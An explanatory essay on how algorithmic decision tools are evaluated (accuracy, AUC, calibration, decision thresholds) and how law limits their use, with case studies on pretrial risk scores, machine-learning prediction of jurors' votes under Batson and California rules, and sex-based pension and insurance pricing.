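# Predictive performance and legal permissibility in the evaluation of algorithmic decision tools

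## What a benchmark measures and what the law asks

An algorithmic decision tool is a formula or computer program that estimates what a person will do, so that an official or a company can act on the estimate. Judges in the United States see scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Employers rank applicants by predicted performance, insurers set prices by predicted claims, and welfare offices use predicted fraud to choose which files to investigate.

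Most risk assessment tools used in criminal courts are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one case of advanced machine learning in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Researchers judge a tool by its predictive performance, meaning how closely its predictions match what later happens in cases not used to build it. Permissibility is whether anyone may use the tool for a given decision, which depends on law and moral argument. A tool that predicts well may still be impermissible to use, most visibly in legally constrained decisions, where law limits who may decide, on what grounds, by what procedure and with what proof.

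### Testing a tool

Developers fit a formula to records of past cases with known outcomes. The formula can match those records closely by fitting chance patterns in them, so developers set some records aside beforehand and test the finished tool on those. A benchmark score usually means the result on this held-out data. It describes performance on cases like those in the developers' records, so a court in another state, with different defendants and policing, needs separate evidence of how well the tool performs there.

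The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, but it is very misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and the police arrest 50 of them again. The base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, is 5%. A tool that predicts no arrest for anybody is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it identifies none of the 50 people who were arrested again.

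Another tool flags 100 people, 30 of whom have a new arrest. It misses 20 and wrongly flags 70 (a false positive rate of 70 in 950, or about 7%), so it makes 90 mistakes and its accuracy is 91%. That is the lower accuracy of the two, although the people it flags have six times the average risk.

This is why AUC, short for "area under the curve", is popular. AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The do-nothing tool with 95% accuracy gives everybody the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Real tools do somewhat better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one systematic review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and another that found 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

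AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a person correctly scored at 40% now has a score of 20%. Checking calibration would reveal this error. A tool is calibrated if, among people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 5% of the 1,000 defendants have the outcome, a tool that gives each of them a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between them. A judge who reads "30%" on a form is relying on calibration, but very few validation studies of these tools report it.

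Arrest data are also flawed because they leave out crimes that nobody reported and vary with the number of police in a district. No one knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so the test covers only the people whom judges released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that predict missed court dates, which courts record directly, more than studies that predict rearrest.

### From a risk to a decision

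Say the tool is excellent, and a defendant's risk really is 60%. Should the judge detain? The number alone gives no answer.

Let p be the risk. Suppose that wrongly detaining a person costs c1 and wrongly releasing one costs c2. A detention turns out wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. A release turns out wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c2. Detention is the cheaper choice only when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to

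p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the score above which the court detains a defendant. If a wrongful detention and a wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a defendant who scores 60% is detained. If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, and the same defendant is released.

Developers weigh missed cases against false alarms when they choose a cut-off, even if they don't realize it. The usual cut-off of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, as *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out, while a cut-off of 33% treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Ranking tools by accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad, according to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

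In contrast to the example above, Philadelphia's probation and parole department chose to count a missed case as ten times worse than a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a letter about a forecasting model that used this ratio, reports that treating everybody as low risk would have cost less than following the model. With the same predictions, the two would have cost the same at a ratio of 15 to 1, and the model would have cut costs by 38% at 100 to 1.

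So where do the costs come from? One approach expresses them in crimes. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), c is the cost of a detention in units of crime prevented, so that detaining a person with risk p gains p − c and is worthwhile only if p is larger than c. This version makes plain something that is easy to miss in the first formula: detention also harms the person who really would have offended. (The two agree if c2 is the harm of the crime minus the cost of the detention that would have prevented it.)

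In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure that cost by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On those figures, c is 1 for a month's detention meant to prevent an aggravated assault, so only certainty that the assault would otherwise happen could justify it. The highest-risk group on one widely used tool had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to hold forty such people for a month to avert one offence.

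Many people would reject this arithmetic, most obviously because an accused person is not in the same position as a crime victim and, they would say, the accused person's suffering should count for less. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge the pull of this intuition but reply that such a discount is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Held-out data could not settle that disagreement. "Cost" may also be the wrong measure for part of the problem, because needless detention arguably violates a right as well as doing harm. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) leaves open how a decision under risk should weigh the two.

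### The legal questions

When a judge reviews a decision based on a score, legislatures and earlier courts have already partly settled how much weight to give each kind of error.

- Is there legal authority? A Royal Commission found Australia's automated welfare debts "neither fair nor legal", words that the attorney-general, Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, repeated when the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.
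- Are the grounds allowed? US federal prosecutors cannot obtain a detention hearing merely by alleging danger; the case must fit a situation on the bail statute's list, such as a crime of violence or a serious risk of flight, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* explains.
- Is the proof sufficient? In the same hearings the government must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, but flight risk only by a preponderance, meaning more likely than not.
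- Do groups receive equal treatment? In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the judges held that a Welsh police force had breached its equality duty by not making reasonable enquiries into whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex.
- Can the person see and contest the reasons? An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on an automated credit score, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) entitles the customer to an explanation clear enough to challenge.
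- Is the intrusion proportionate? In the Welsh case the judges thought it was, because the possible benefits were great and the effect on the man who sued was minor.

Test results help answer some legal questions about a tool but not others. Proportionality depends partly on benefit, and a tool that cannot predict brings little. Equal treatment often depends on error rates, which can differ between groups even when a tool is calibrated for each, as in the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. Error rates alone cannot settle that question, because the law in general prohibits discrimination without preferring one fairness measure to another, as *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) observes. Even an AUC of 0.99 would not help show that a decision-maker has legal authority to use the tool.

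The question of proof is the easiest to confuse with prediction, because both seem to come as percentages. The standard of proof governs how confident a judge must be in a finding, so a risk score of 80% is not the same as proof to a standard of 80%. To have a defendant detained as dangerous, a federal prosecutor must establish that no conditions of release will reasonably assure the community's safety, and the defendant's risk is part of that finding. A judge could be quite sure that a defendant's risk is 20%, or quite unsure of a score of 80% from a tool built on another population.

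### Protected characteristics and proxies

The law forbids basing certain kinds of decisions on traits such as race or sex, known as protected characteristics. Some US statutes also prohibit neutral rules that have a disparate impact, meaning they disproportionately harm a protected group, unless the user can justify the rules.

The simple way to comply is to delete the protected characteristic from the data, and the risk tools in American courts do leave out race. But permitted inputs, called proxies, can still carry information about it. A postcode can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. So can age, because Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants. Age also predicts reoffending, so a developer can't drop every proxy without losing much of the tool's predictive power.

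Deleting a protected attribute can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Research cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that a tool that ignores sex may overstate women's risk of reoffending, because it treats them like men with the same record.

An ordinary benchmark compares a tool's scores only with a reasonable stand-in for the outcome, so a developer who relies on it may approve a tool whose scores are also highly predictive of race or gender. To detect this, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds the forbidden attribute to the evaluation data, so that the evaluator can see how well the scores predict it.

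### Legal and moral permissibility

Permissibility has two senses. A use is legally permissible if no rule of law forbids it, and normatively permissible if it is morally defensible. People often infer one from the other, but some uses are legal without being morally defensible, and vice versa.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a commercial algorithm that large US health systems used to pick patients for extra care as lawful but wrong. The algorithm did not use race, complied with privacy law and, by this account, broke no regulator's rule. It predicted future health costs accurately for every group, but the hospitals treated cost as a measure of need, which is itself a choice of values. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients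 with the same score. Predicting illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

South Wales Police used face recognition at about 50 deployments, scanning perhaps 500,000 faces and automatically deleting the images that matched nobody on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found that the effect on Edward Bridges, who sued, was minor, and noted that there was no clear evidence of bias in the software. The police still lost, mainly because there was no clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on the watchlist.

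London's police later wrote such rules, and in April 2026 they defeated a court challenge to them. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers stopped after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. This happened some months before the police adopted the policy at issue, and the challenge concerned only whether that policy left officers too much discretion. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court of Justice said that it was not concerned with the merits of the technology, and refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that the other claimant directs, said that Thompson was seeking to appeal. In November the government announced that it intends to replace the present patchwork of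 laws with a statute, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

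## Jury selection: a model that predicted jurors better than consultants

American trial lawyers help choose the jurors who will decide their case. In voir dire, the judge and the lawyers question a panel of citizens, and each side may then remove some of them. A challenge for cause needs a legal ground, such as bias, and the judge's approval. A peremptory challenge, or strike, needs no stated reason, but each side gets a limited number. California allows each side six in an ordinary civil case and twenty where the charge carries death or life imprisonment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 645* (2025).

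A strike is more useful to a lawyer who can predict how a juror will vote, so litigants with money hire jury consultants, who read the jurors' questionnaires and advise the lawyer whom to remove. The profession has no uniform credentials, and researchers have rarely checked its predictions. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni et al., 2026) tested consultants' predictions and gave two machine-learning models the same task.

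### The experiment

The researchers recruited 410 people online as mock jurors. Each filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and opinions, then read a summary of a wrongful-termination lawsuit and sided with the plaintiff (the dismissed worker), the defence (the employer) or neither. The researchers left out anyone who chose neither. This makes prediction easier than it would be with a real panel, which includes undecided people.

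Three professional consultants read the same questionnaires and case materials without seeing the verdicts or one another's answers. Each labelled every juror as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence, and the majority label counted as their prediction. The three mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

Murthy and colleagues trained two models on 273 jurors and tested them once on the other 137. One was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The other, k-nearest neighbours, finds the earlier jurors whose answers most resemble a new juror's and predicts whatever most of them chose.

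The consultants correctly predicted 69.3% of the test jurors, nearest neighbours 79.6% and the random forest 81.8%. Judging these percentages requires a baseline, which readers can calculate from the published precision (of the jurors predicted to favour a side, the share who did) and recall (the share of that side's jurors whom the predictor found). The published figures fit a test group with 78 jurors on one side and 59 on the other, and the larger side is almost certainly the plaintiff's.

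| Predictor | Right, of 137 | Right about the 78 plaintiff jurors | Right about the 59 defence jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "plaintiff" | 78 (57%) | 78 | 0 |
| Consultants' majority | 95 (69.3%) | 59 | 36 |
| Nearest neighbours | 109 (79.6%) | 69 | 40 |
| Random forest | 112 (81.8%) | 67 | 45 |

A person who knew nothing about any individual juror could have scored 57%. The consultants predicted 17 more jurors correctly than that, and the random forest predicted 34 more. The forest was right and the consultants wrong on 21 jurors, while the reverse was true on only four. The forest was 12.3 percentage points more accurate than the consultants, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 19.7, so its lead is unlikely to be luck but could be fairly small. It beat nearest neighbours by three jurors, which is too few to mean much.

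The test is weaker evidence of what a lawyer would gain in court. A lawyer with six strikes needs to find the six most hostile people, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how well a model does that. The researchers did not check calibration either. The training and test jurors all read the same case summary, so the models learned how people react to one lawsuit. For another lawsuit, a lawyer would probably need a few hundred new mock jurors.

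Murthy and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Online volunteers may differ from people summoned by a court, the study used only one civil case, and real consultants also watch and listen to jurors. No jury deliberated. One of the most useful questions was which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in an employment discrimination case, which is close to asking for the verdict. People may answer that more guardedly in open court.

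*AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*, a 2023 ABA Journal article, described the engineer Ashwin Murthy as the founder of Jurypicks, a California startup that was building jury-analysis software and used a wrongful-termination case as an example. The study's first author has the same name and lists Amazon as an affiliation. The researchers declare no conflicts of interest and no outside funding.

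The researchers did not compare error rates between groups, look for proxies or carry out a legal review. They present their results only as evidence of performance, "not as validation of legally permissible deployment".

### What the model learned

The model seems closer to being lawful because adding demographic information such as race and gender to the jurors' opinions did not change the accuracy of either model. The researchers conclude that the predictive signal comes mainly from attitudes, and that this supports attitude-based models where the law restricts jury selection.

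But the three attitude questions that most helped the forest separate the two sides were about race and diversity. The questions were whether diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups (0.155), whether employers should consider race as one factor in hiring and promotion (0.136), and whether saying "I don't see color" indicates racial bias (0.125). The scores measure how much each question helped and add up to 1 across all questions, so these three make up 42% of the total.

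Adding race may have made no difference because race had nothing to do with the verdicts, or because Black and white jurors answered these questions so differently that their answers already contained most of what their race would have added. The accuracy would be the same in either case. Telling the two apart would require checking how well the answers, or the model's scores, predict a juror's race, which Murthy and colleagues did not do.

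The researchers also label the question about race in hiring "demographic", although it asks for an opinion, and elsewhere they write that demographic variables are not among the most predictive. The label is probably a mistake, but it makes the comparison hard to interpret. If they removed that question from the attitudes-only version, the forest lost its second-best predictor and still got exactly 112 jurors right. If they kept it, the attitudes-only version contained an item they themselves call demographic. They promise to release the code and data, which should show whether they removed it.

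### Batson's three steps

Whether a lawyer could act on such a prediction depends on the court. The rule that applies throughout the United States comes from *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection if they strike jurors because of race. Judges apply it in three steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026):

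1. The objecting lawyer points to facts suggesting that race was the basis for a strike.
2. The lawyer who made the strike gives a race-neutral reason.
3. The objecting lawyer may argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it was the real one.

Lawyers usually prove pretext by showing that the other side kept white jurors with the same trait. At Terry Pitchford's murder trial in Mississippi, his lawyer never reached that comparison. The prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors. The stated reasons were that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth, like Pitchford, was young, unmarried and a father. The judge accepted each reason as race-neutral and moved on without hearing a reply. A jury of eleven white people and one Black person convicted Pitchford, and he was sentenced to death.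 In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Pitchford because the trial judge had skipped the third step.

In *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991), an injury claim in which the company had used two of its three strikes on Black jurors, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to private parties in civil cases. An employer's lawyer in a wrongful-termination suit must therefore follow it too. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994), a paternity suit in which a lawyer had struck a series of men, the Court extended the rule to strikes based on sex.

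In that case the majority found almost no support for the idea that men would side with the man and women with the mother. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, considered the possibility that sex does predict how jurors think. O'Connor wrote that any such correlation is legally irrelevant because the ban is "a special rule of relevance" and not a claim about the facts. On this view, a lawyer who strikes men because they are men can't justify the strikes with a study proving that men vote differently, or with a more accurate model.

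The ban does not cover strikes based on traits that are merely more common in one group. Under *J.E.B.*, lawyers may still remove jurors for characteristics "disproportionately associated with one gender", as long as they do not use gender itself as a proxy for bias. The *Batson* test depends on the lawyer's motive, so courts can allow strikes made for a sincere neutral reason even if those strikes remove far more Black jurors than white ones.

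Guo (2026), in *Batson's Blind Spot*, analysed prosecutors' strikes in one Mississippi court district, using trial records from 1992 to 2017. After adjusting for 120 other factors, including jurors' answers in court, Guo found that prosecutors struck Black jurors 37 percentage points more often than comparable white jurors. The gap was especially wide among people who knew the defendant or had a friend or relative accused of a crime. Prosecutors have an obvious neutral reason to strike such people, but they seem to have used it much more readily against Black jurors.

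A computer ranking could make such cases harder to prove. A lawyer who followed the ranking strictly would treat Black and white jurors with the same score alike, so the objecting lawyer could not point to a favoured white juror. This would improve on what happened in Mississippi if the score were fair. But if the score depended on answers that differ by race, the jury could end up just as white.

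### California's stricter test

In 2020, California's legislature replaced *Batson*'s test of motive, at first only for criminal trials. Under section 231.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure (current text in GovBuddy's *SB 645*, 2025), a judge must uphold an objection to a strike if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable observer would think the juror's race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits played a part in it. "Substantial likelihood" means more than a mere possibility but less than the "more likely than not" standard requires. The objecting party does not have to prove that the lawyer meant to discriminate.

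The statute also lists 13 reasons for a strike that judges must presume invalid. They include distrust of the police, a belief that the criminal law has been enforced in a discriminatory manner, a close relationship with someone who has been arrested, the juror's neighbourhood, having a child outside marriage, receiving state benefits and being unemployed. A lawyer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would see the reason as unrelated to the juror's group, and that it bears on the juror's ability to be fair. Three of the four strikes at Pitchford's trial were based on reasons that California judges would have to presume invalid.

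Several of these traits may well predict votes. For instance, a juror who distrusts the police seems more likely to doubt a police witness. The legislature still made such reasons very hard to use.

This regime was due to cover every civil trial from 1 January 2026, under a version of the California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 231.7* (2024) that the legislature has since repealed. Plaintiffs' and defense lawyers jointly sponsored a bill, SB 645, to keep civil cases out permanently, arguing that strikes were misused almost entirely in criminal cases. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they found 1,569 California appellate decisions citing *Batson*, of which only 10 were civil. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only disputes that reached an appeal.

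The sponsors had a better argument about relevance. When a police officer sues the department for punishing a whistleblower, a juror's distrust of the police bears directly on the case, so a lawyer might have a good reason, unrelated to race, to ask about it.

A compromise bill that became law in October 2025 exempts most civil cases from section 231.7 but keeps the stricter test for claims of civil rights violations, for damages after hate crimes and for proceedings to commit a person to an institution. The civil rights claims include any claim under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, whether for discrimination, harassment or retaliation. The party bringing such a claim must notify the court and the other side before trial that the stricter procedure applies. Peverini's *Ending the legislative year with a bang* describes the law as expanding protection. It does so compared with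 2025, when the statute covered no civil cases, but it covers far fewer of them than the rule that was about to take effect would have.

### One answer in five courtrooms

Suppose that jurors who reject the idea that diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups tend to side with a dismissed worker. The importance scores don't show which side this attitude favours, but the worker's seems likely. The random forest predicts a high chance that one of these jurors, a Black woman, will favour the worker. The employer's lawyer strikes her, and the worker's lawyer objects. The prediction is equally accurate wherever the trial takes place.

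Under *Batson*, which applies in federal court, the employer's lawyer can cite the juror's answer as a race-neutral reason for the strike because it is an opinion. The judge then decides whether it was the real reason. The strike will probably stand if the lawyer also struck white jurors who gave the same answer, but the judge may well disallow it if the lawyer kept them.

If the worker sues only for breach of contract in a California court, the result should be much the same, because the judge must still find that purposeful discrimination is more likely than not. Herman notes in *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection* that courts have generally permitted strikes based on age or marital status. However, a separate California statute forbids a lawyer to assume from these traits that a juror is biased, so a model that used them would face a further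 obstacle there.

If the worker claimed race discrimination under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, section 231.7 would apply. Opinions about diversity programmes are not among the 13 suspect reasons. But the judge may consider whether race bears on the facts of the case and whether the reason might be disproportionately associated with race, and here both would count against the strike. The employer's lawyer could reply that views on workplace discrimination are directly relevant to a discrimination case, but the objection to the strike might well succeed even if the judge thought the lawyer was sincere. The unemployed juror is in a stronger position, because a strike based on employment status, which Murthy and colleagues also asked about, would be presumed invalid.

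In a California criminal trial, the nearest equivalent is a juror's belief that the law has been enforced in a discriminatory way. That belief is on the list, so the judge must presume that a strike based on it is invalid, however well the belief predicts an acquittal.

Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022. A lawyer there would have to persuade the judge that the woman could not be fair, and a model's ranking would be poor evidence of that.

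### The lawyer's duty to understand the tool

A lawyer who makes an unlawful strike may also face professional discipline. Some states have adopted Rule 8.4(g) of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules of conduct, which forbids discrimination in legal practice on grounds that include race, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In July 2025 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 517 on how the rule applies to strikes.

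The committee concluded that a lawyer breaks the rule by making a strike that the lawyer knows or reasonably should know is unlawful discrimination. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, neither a client's instructions nor advice from a consultant or an AI program excuses the strike. If a consultant offers a neutral reason for a strike that looks discriminatory, the lawyer has to find out whether the reason is sincere.

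The committee also imagined a program that ranks jurors by race or gender without the lawyer's knowledge and supplies neutral-sounding reasons. The lawyer could then commit purposeful discrimination under *Batson* without intending to, according to the passage reprinted in Ethics Alarms' *The ABA Doubles Down On An Unethical SCOTUS Ruling* (2025), a post otherwise hostile to the opinion. Lawyers should therefore check the program enough to gain "a general understanding of the methodology". *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics* (Blazejewski, 2025), drawing on the ABA's earlier guidance on AI, explains that they can instead consult someone who has that understanding.

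A lawyer who asked how the random forest works would learn, accurately, that it was trained on hundreds of jurors' opinions and that the main version left out race and gender. The lawyer would still not know whether the scores differ by race. Finding out would require comparing the scores of Black and white jurors, which few lawyers could do without the developer's help.

In *Stacking the Deck*, Serra (2026) doubts that *Batson* can deal with statistical models, because courts look for intent and a judge could not discern any in a model. Serra would have judges look at the pattern of strikes instead, and would require audits of the tools. The committee's example suggests that a court could sometimes treat a lawyer's reliance on a biased ranking as purposeful discrimination, but the committee called this only "conceivable".

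Under the opinion, a strike that discriminates on a lawful ground does not violate Rule 8.4(g), even if the rule names that ground. Where the law allows strikes based on age, for example, a lawyer may knowingly follow a ranking that relies on age.

### Products and access

Companies already sell this kind of analysis. Momus Analytics scores and ranks jurors, and says it does not use race, sex, religion, age or country of origin. Jury-X, a service for plaintiffs' lawyers, researches jurors' backgrounds before trial and gives each one a bias score as they answer questions in court, according to Legaltech Hub's *Jury-X*. Other companies simulate jurors, and one of them, Courtroom, advertises more than 90% accuracy, according to Pulse 2.0's *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding*. A buyer can't compare that figure with the random forest's 81.8% without knowing what Courtroom counted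 as a correct prediction and how often a simple guess would have been right.

Serra examined commercial platforms and found that they relied on neutral-looking facts that correlate with race, such as postcodes, surnames and ways of speaking. In tests, some also advised users on how to get around *Batson* objections. Momus says it leaves race out of its inputs, but that would not by itself prevent it from relying on facts that correlate with race.

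The best argument for these tools is that they could spread an advantage that only rich litigants now have. *The Big Data Jury* (Ferguson, 2016) cites an estimate that a full-service consultant can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while a mock jury costs $2,000 to $20,000. Murthy and colleagues hope that standardised models could help public defenders and small firms, and Serra, despite the criticisms, agrees that AI could widen access. A model like Murthy and colleagues' would be much cheaper than a consultant, but somebody would still have to recruit mock jurors for each new case, which a public defender with a heavy caseload could rarely do. A shared model for common charges might work if it held up from one case to the next, but nobody has shown that it would.

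Ferguson also hopes that better information would reduce discrimination, because lawyers who know almost nothing about a juror fall back on stereotypes of race and gender. This is plausible for a hurried lawyer with a one-page form, but it fits the Mississippi evidence badly. Guo recounts the case of Curtis Flowers, a Black man who stood trial for murder six times. Across the six trials, the prosecutor struck 41 of the 42 Black jurors he had the chance to remove. At the sixth, he asked the Black jurors he struck an average of 29 questions each, and the white jurors who ended up on the jury an average of one. He knew far more about the people he removed than about the white jurors he kept, and each extra answer gave him another possible race-neutral reason for striking them.

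## Sex in pensions and insurance: accurate predictions that the law forbids

When the Supreme Court forbade lawyers to strike jurors because of their sex, the majority doubted that sex predicted jurors' votes at all. The link between sex and pension costs was not in doubt. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension that pays a fixed monthly sum for life costs more to provide for the average woman.

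### Pension contributions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension plan for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Men and women of the same age, salary and length of service received the same monthly pension. From mortality tables and its own records, the department concluded that its female employees would live a few years longer on average, so it deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. One woman's contributions came to $18,171.40 with interest, while a man in the same position would have contributed $12,843.53. (That gap is much wider than 14.84%, and the judges did not explain why.)

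A group of women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from discriminating against "any individual" in pay because of that individual's sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted the department's generalisation as "unquestionably true". But many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay and would never receive the extra years of pension meant to compensate them. Because the statute protects "any individual", Stevens asked whether the department treated each woman differently because of her sex, rather than whether women as a group received pensions worth what they had contributed.

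The department replied that it was charging for longevity, not sex. Stevens pointed out that longevity depends on many things, including smoking, and that the department had looked only at sex. Because its rule sorted people entirely by sex, it separated long-lived people from short-lived people only roughly.

The department's better argument was that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would pay for part of the women's pensions. Stevens answered that some members always subsidise others in group insurance. In figures from around 1950, a married man of 20 could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced man of 20 only to 60.6, yet nobody thought it unfair for unmarried workers to subsidise the pensions of married ones. The department also ran a death-benefit plan to which men and women contributed equally, although by its own reasoning the women should have paid less. The same reasoning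 would let an employer charge by race, since a white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9.

The *Manhart* decision was limited in scope. The Court refused to order refunds, fearing that they could harm pension funds. Stevens also wrote that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers could still offer women less per month. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, found this close to contradictory. In *Arizona v. Norris* (1983) the Court narrowed this option by ruling against an employer whose chosen insurers all paid women less. Nathalie Norris's lawyer told the justices that the plan offered women $34 a month less than men, or about $8,000 less by the age of 85, according to Education Week (1983). Neither case stops an insurer from charging by sex when it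 sells directly to the public.

### Beer in Oklahoma

The Oklahoma law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren* (1976) rested on weaker statistics. It let shops sell low-alcohol beer to women at 18 but to men only at 21, and the state defended the difference as a road-safety measure. The state's most relevant evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, and 0.18% of women the same age.

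Suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,000 women of that age. The police arrest about 20 of the men and two of the women, so a rule that flags every man catches 20 of the 22 people arrested. The rule's AUC is about 0.71, as high as that of the better pretrial risk tools, but it also flags 980 men who were not arrested.

Seven justices voted to strike down the law, and the majority called a correlation of 2% an "unduly tenuous" basis for treating maleness as a proxy for drunk driving. Justice Stevens, who agreed, objected to "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%". The majority also distrusted the arrest figures, because police may have arrested reckless young men and escorted the young women home. In a roadside survey, 14.6% of male drivers under 20 had measurable alcohol in their blood, compared with 11.5% of female drivers. The law also did little for safety, because a man of 19 could legally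 drink beer that a woman of 18 had bought.

Accuracy mattered in Oklahoma's case, unlike in *Manhart*, because a state that classifies people by sex must show that the classification is substantially related to an important aim. A much closer correlation might have helped Oklahoma, but this is not certain, since the majority noted that the Court had already rejected sex-based rules with far better statistics behind them. The justices also noted that one national study had found black teenagers the least likely to drink moderately or heavily, so a state relying on statistics alone might have sold beer to them and to no other teenagers.

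### The European ruling

The European Commission proposed a ban on sex-based insurance prices in 2003 but dropped the idea under pressure, according to Birkbeck's *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*. The compromise directive that the EU adopted in 2004 required equal prices for men and women, but let member states exempt their insurers if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) reports that almost all states used the exemption for car insurance and all of them used it for life insurance and pensions.

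Two Belgian men who paid more for life insurance than women of their age challenged Belgium's exemption, together with the consumer association Test-Achats. They won at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). The judges reasoned that the directive aimed for equal premiums, and that this aim presupposes men and women are in comparable situations. An exemption with no end date worked against that aim, so the court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

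The judges did not ask whether the insurers' statistics were right, so better statistics would not have saved the exemption. A writer in the Solicitors Journal complained, with some justice, of "meagre and inadequate reasoning". The judges inferred from the directive that men and women are comparable, but it also contained the exemption, which suggests that the governments that agreed to it thought the sexes were sometimes not comparable. The court's adviser had dealt with the substance in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2010), where she thought it a sweeping assumption that sex itself explains the gap in life expectancy.

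### What happened to prices

British car insurance had the widest gaps. In 2011 the average comprehensive policy cost men £728 and women £655, but at ages 17 to 20 it cost men £2,976 and women £1,694 (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2011). If the two young groups had been equal in size and nobody had changed their behaviour, a single price would have been £2,335, £641 more for each young woman and £641 less for each young man. *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says* (Out-Law News) reported that the UK Treasury expected women of all ages to pay over £900 million a year more.

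The first figures seemed to confirm this. Within a month of the ban, women aged 17 to 19 were paying 22.1% more, or £231, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013). A survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, found that prices rose about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and stayed roughly the same for young men. The effect looks smaller over a full year. The comparison site GoCompare examined seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall. Only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9, according to Newcastle University (2016).

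The £9 is a poor measure of what the ban cost young women, because prices were falling for other drivers. Relative to the average, they ended up roughly £155 worse off. Even that figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without an unaffected country as a control, so it can't separate the ban's effect from other market changes that year.

The average gap between men's and women's insurance prices fell from £73 in 2011 to £27 just after the ban, according to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* shows that in early 2025, people who gave their title as "Mr" still received higher quotes than people of the same age with other titles. The comparison sites say that insurers don't price by title.

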